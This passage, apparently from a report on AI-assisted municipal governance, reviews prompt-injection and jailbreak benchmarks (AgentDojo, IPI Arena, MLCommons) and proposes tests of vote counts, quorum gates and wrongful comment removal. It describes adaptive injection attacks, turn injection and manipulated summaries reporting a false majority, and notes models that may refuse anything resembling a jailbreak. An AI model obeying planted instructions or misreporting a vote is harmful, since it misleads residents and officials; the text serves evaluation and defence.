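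| Attack | Maximum attempts | Qwen3.6-35B, scenarios broken | Claude Haiku 5.5, scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's own text | 1 | 10.4% | 4 of 97 |
| One text per catalogue item | 133 | 24.4% | 5 of 97 |
| Catalogue texts with rewrites | 529 | 42.9% | 6 of 97 |
| Rewrites of AgentDojo's text | 601 | 68.2% | 6 of 97 |

Testing Qwen3.6-35B, a freely downloadable model, with only the fixed text would have missed most of what a persistent attacker could do. Claude Haiku 5.5 was much harder to break, and hundreds of extra attempts succeeded in only two more scenarios. Damianakis and Psounis say AutoPI's success rate on Haiku was 20% to 50% higher than three rival tools', but that is a difference of one or two scenarios.

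As with the attacks on Jev, practice on other targets can make a single attempt more effective. After practice on other models and a related set of tasks, the rival tool Climbing the Hill succeeded in 42.6% of the Qwen scenarios with its first attack text.

AutoPI is designed mainly to find many different ways of breaking a model. On Qwen, its successful texts used 31 of the 34 techniques, while those of competing methods used no more than 22. This variety matters because developers train models on the attacks they find, and a model may remain vulnerable to techniques they missed.

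### Results for current models

Google's tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Damianakis and Psounis cite, show how a broad search for attacks can miss a weakness. An adaptive attacker with a range of techniques and 150 attempts broke 40% of the scenarios. When the attacker was limited to turn injection, which imitates the structure of a conversation, the share rose to 64%. The broader search had not made full use of its best technique.

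They also cite Anthropic's finding that early versions of a model became more likely to follow instructions planted in text pasted by a user after they were trained to recognise injections in tool results. An official who copies residents' comments from a public consultation into a chat window is pasting text in this way, so a model's good score on tool results may be a poor measure of the official's risk.

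The most capable models are harder to assess from outside. Damianakis and Psounis did not attack Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 because hundreds of attempts per scenario with four attack tools would have exceeded their budget. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI report their own results on a benchmark whose public version, IPI Arena, has 41 scenarios in tool use, coding and computer use. For this benchmark, Anthropic and Google replay a fixed set of attacks from a public contest, though both also run adaptive tests. Two developers' figures are comparable only if the attackers had similar knowledge and the same number of attempts.

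### The MLCommons benchmark

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether users can get models to produce content they should refuse, such as help with violent crime. Eight freely downloadable models received 264 harmful requests, first as written and then reworded with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a "resilience gap" of 7.57 percentage points. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies to the reworded requests, possibly because they refused anything that looked like a jailbreak.

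Each test is one text prompt and one reply. This version does not cover longer conversations, images, or agents that use tools. Maple and colleagues keep the attack texts secret, which makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass, but the attacks do not adapt to the model.

A high score on this benchmark is weak evidence of how a model would handle a consultation, because a summary that reports a nonexistent majority would usually contain nothing unsafe by the benchmark's definition. AgentDojo and IPI Arena are more relevant because they plant instructions in material that an agent reads. But as their developers and users describe them, none of the three suites tests whether a vote count is correct or whether an action waits for a quorum.

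### What a governance test suite would measure

A suite for AI-assisted governance could borrow methods from all of these tests. The following four questions are a synthesis of the research and the attacks on real votes, not an established standard:

- Can one participant's text change more than one vote?
- Does the reported count equal the count made by code?
- Can the action go ahead after a failed quorum?
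- Does the system wrongly remove honest participants?

The attackers in such a suite should be adaptive and include people. The results should state how many attempts the attackers had, what they saw after each one and whether they had practised elsewhere.

Testers could measure one participant's influence by running the same consultation with and without a hostile comment, much as Maple and colleagues compare plain and reworded requests. They would run each version several times to allow for chance variation, and count how many other people's labels or delegate votes changed. If clean runs on 40 comments typically differ from one another by one label, and attacked runs differ from clean ones by seven, the hostile comment probably accounts for about six of those changes.

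If an attacker manipulates a model's summary, it can change how readers vote. To measure this, testers could show one group a clean summary and another a manipulated one, then ask both to vote. Each group would need about 1,560 people for an 80% chance, a common standard, of detecting a fall in support from 55% to 50%. That is too expensive to repeat after every software update, but a town could do it once before relying on a system.

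Checking the count takes much less work. Testers supply ballots with known totals and compare the announced result with the result from code. The most useful cases are at the boundaries, such as 1,999 and 2,000 ballots, a tie, and a two-thirds vote that falls one short. Any difference is a failure. If a model announces the result, its error rate could still be about 1% after 300 random trials without an error, and an attacker would look for the cases it gets wrong.

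Testers can check the gate without a successful injection. In one experiment in *Bounded Agents* (2026), the testers assume an attacker already controls the model and insert the harmful command directly to see whether the surrounding code blocks it. Testers in the town could try to issue a closure order after a vote with 1,999 ballots, using the model's account, the administrator's account and every other route they can list. They should also try to issue a proper order after a valid vote, because a gate that blocks everything would pass the first test.

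Testers should measure wrongful removals separately, because a system that discarded every comment would be immune to injection. The detector in the AgentDojo comparison cut the attack success rate from 57.7% to 8.0%, but it also halved the number of tasks solved when there was no attack. Tests should include honest comments that a filter might mistake for attacks, such as one urging the council to disregard an earlier traffic survey. They should also include form letters and comments in imperfect English, and report the removal rate for each group.

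When a system cancels a person's vote because it flagged their comment, a small error rate can decide the outcome. If 2,010 residents take part and the filter wrongly removes 1% of them, turnout falls to about 1,990 and the vote fails for lack of a quorum.
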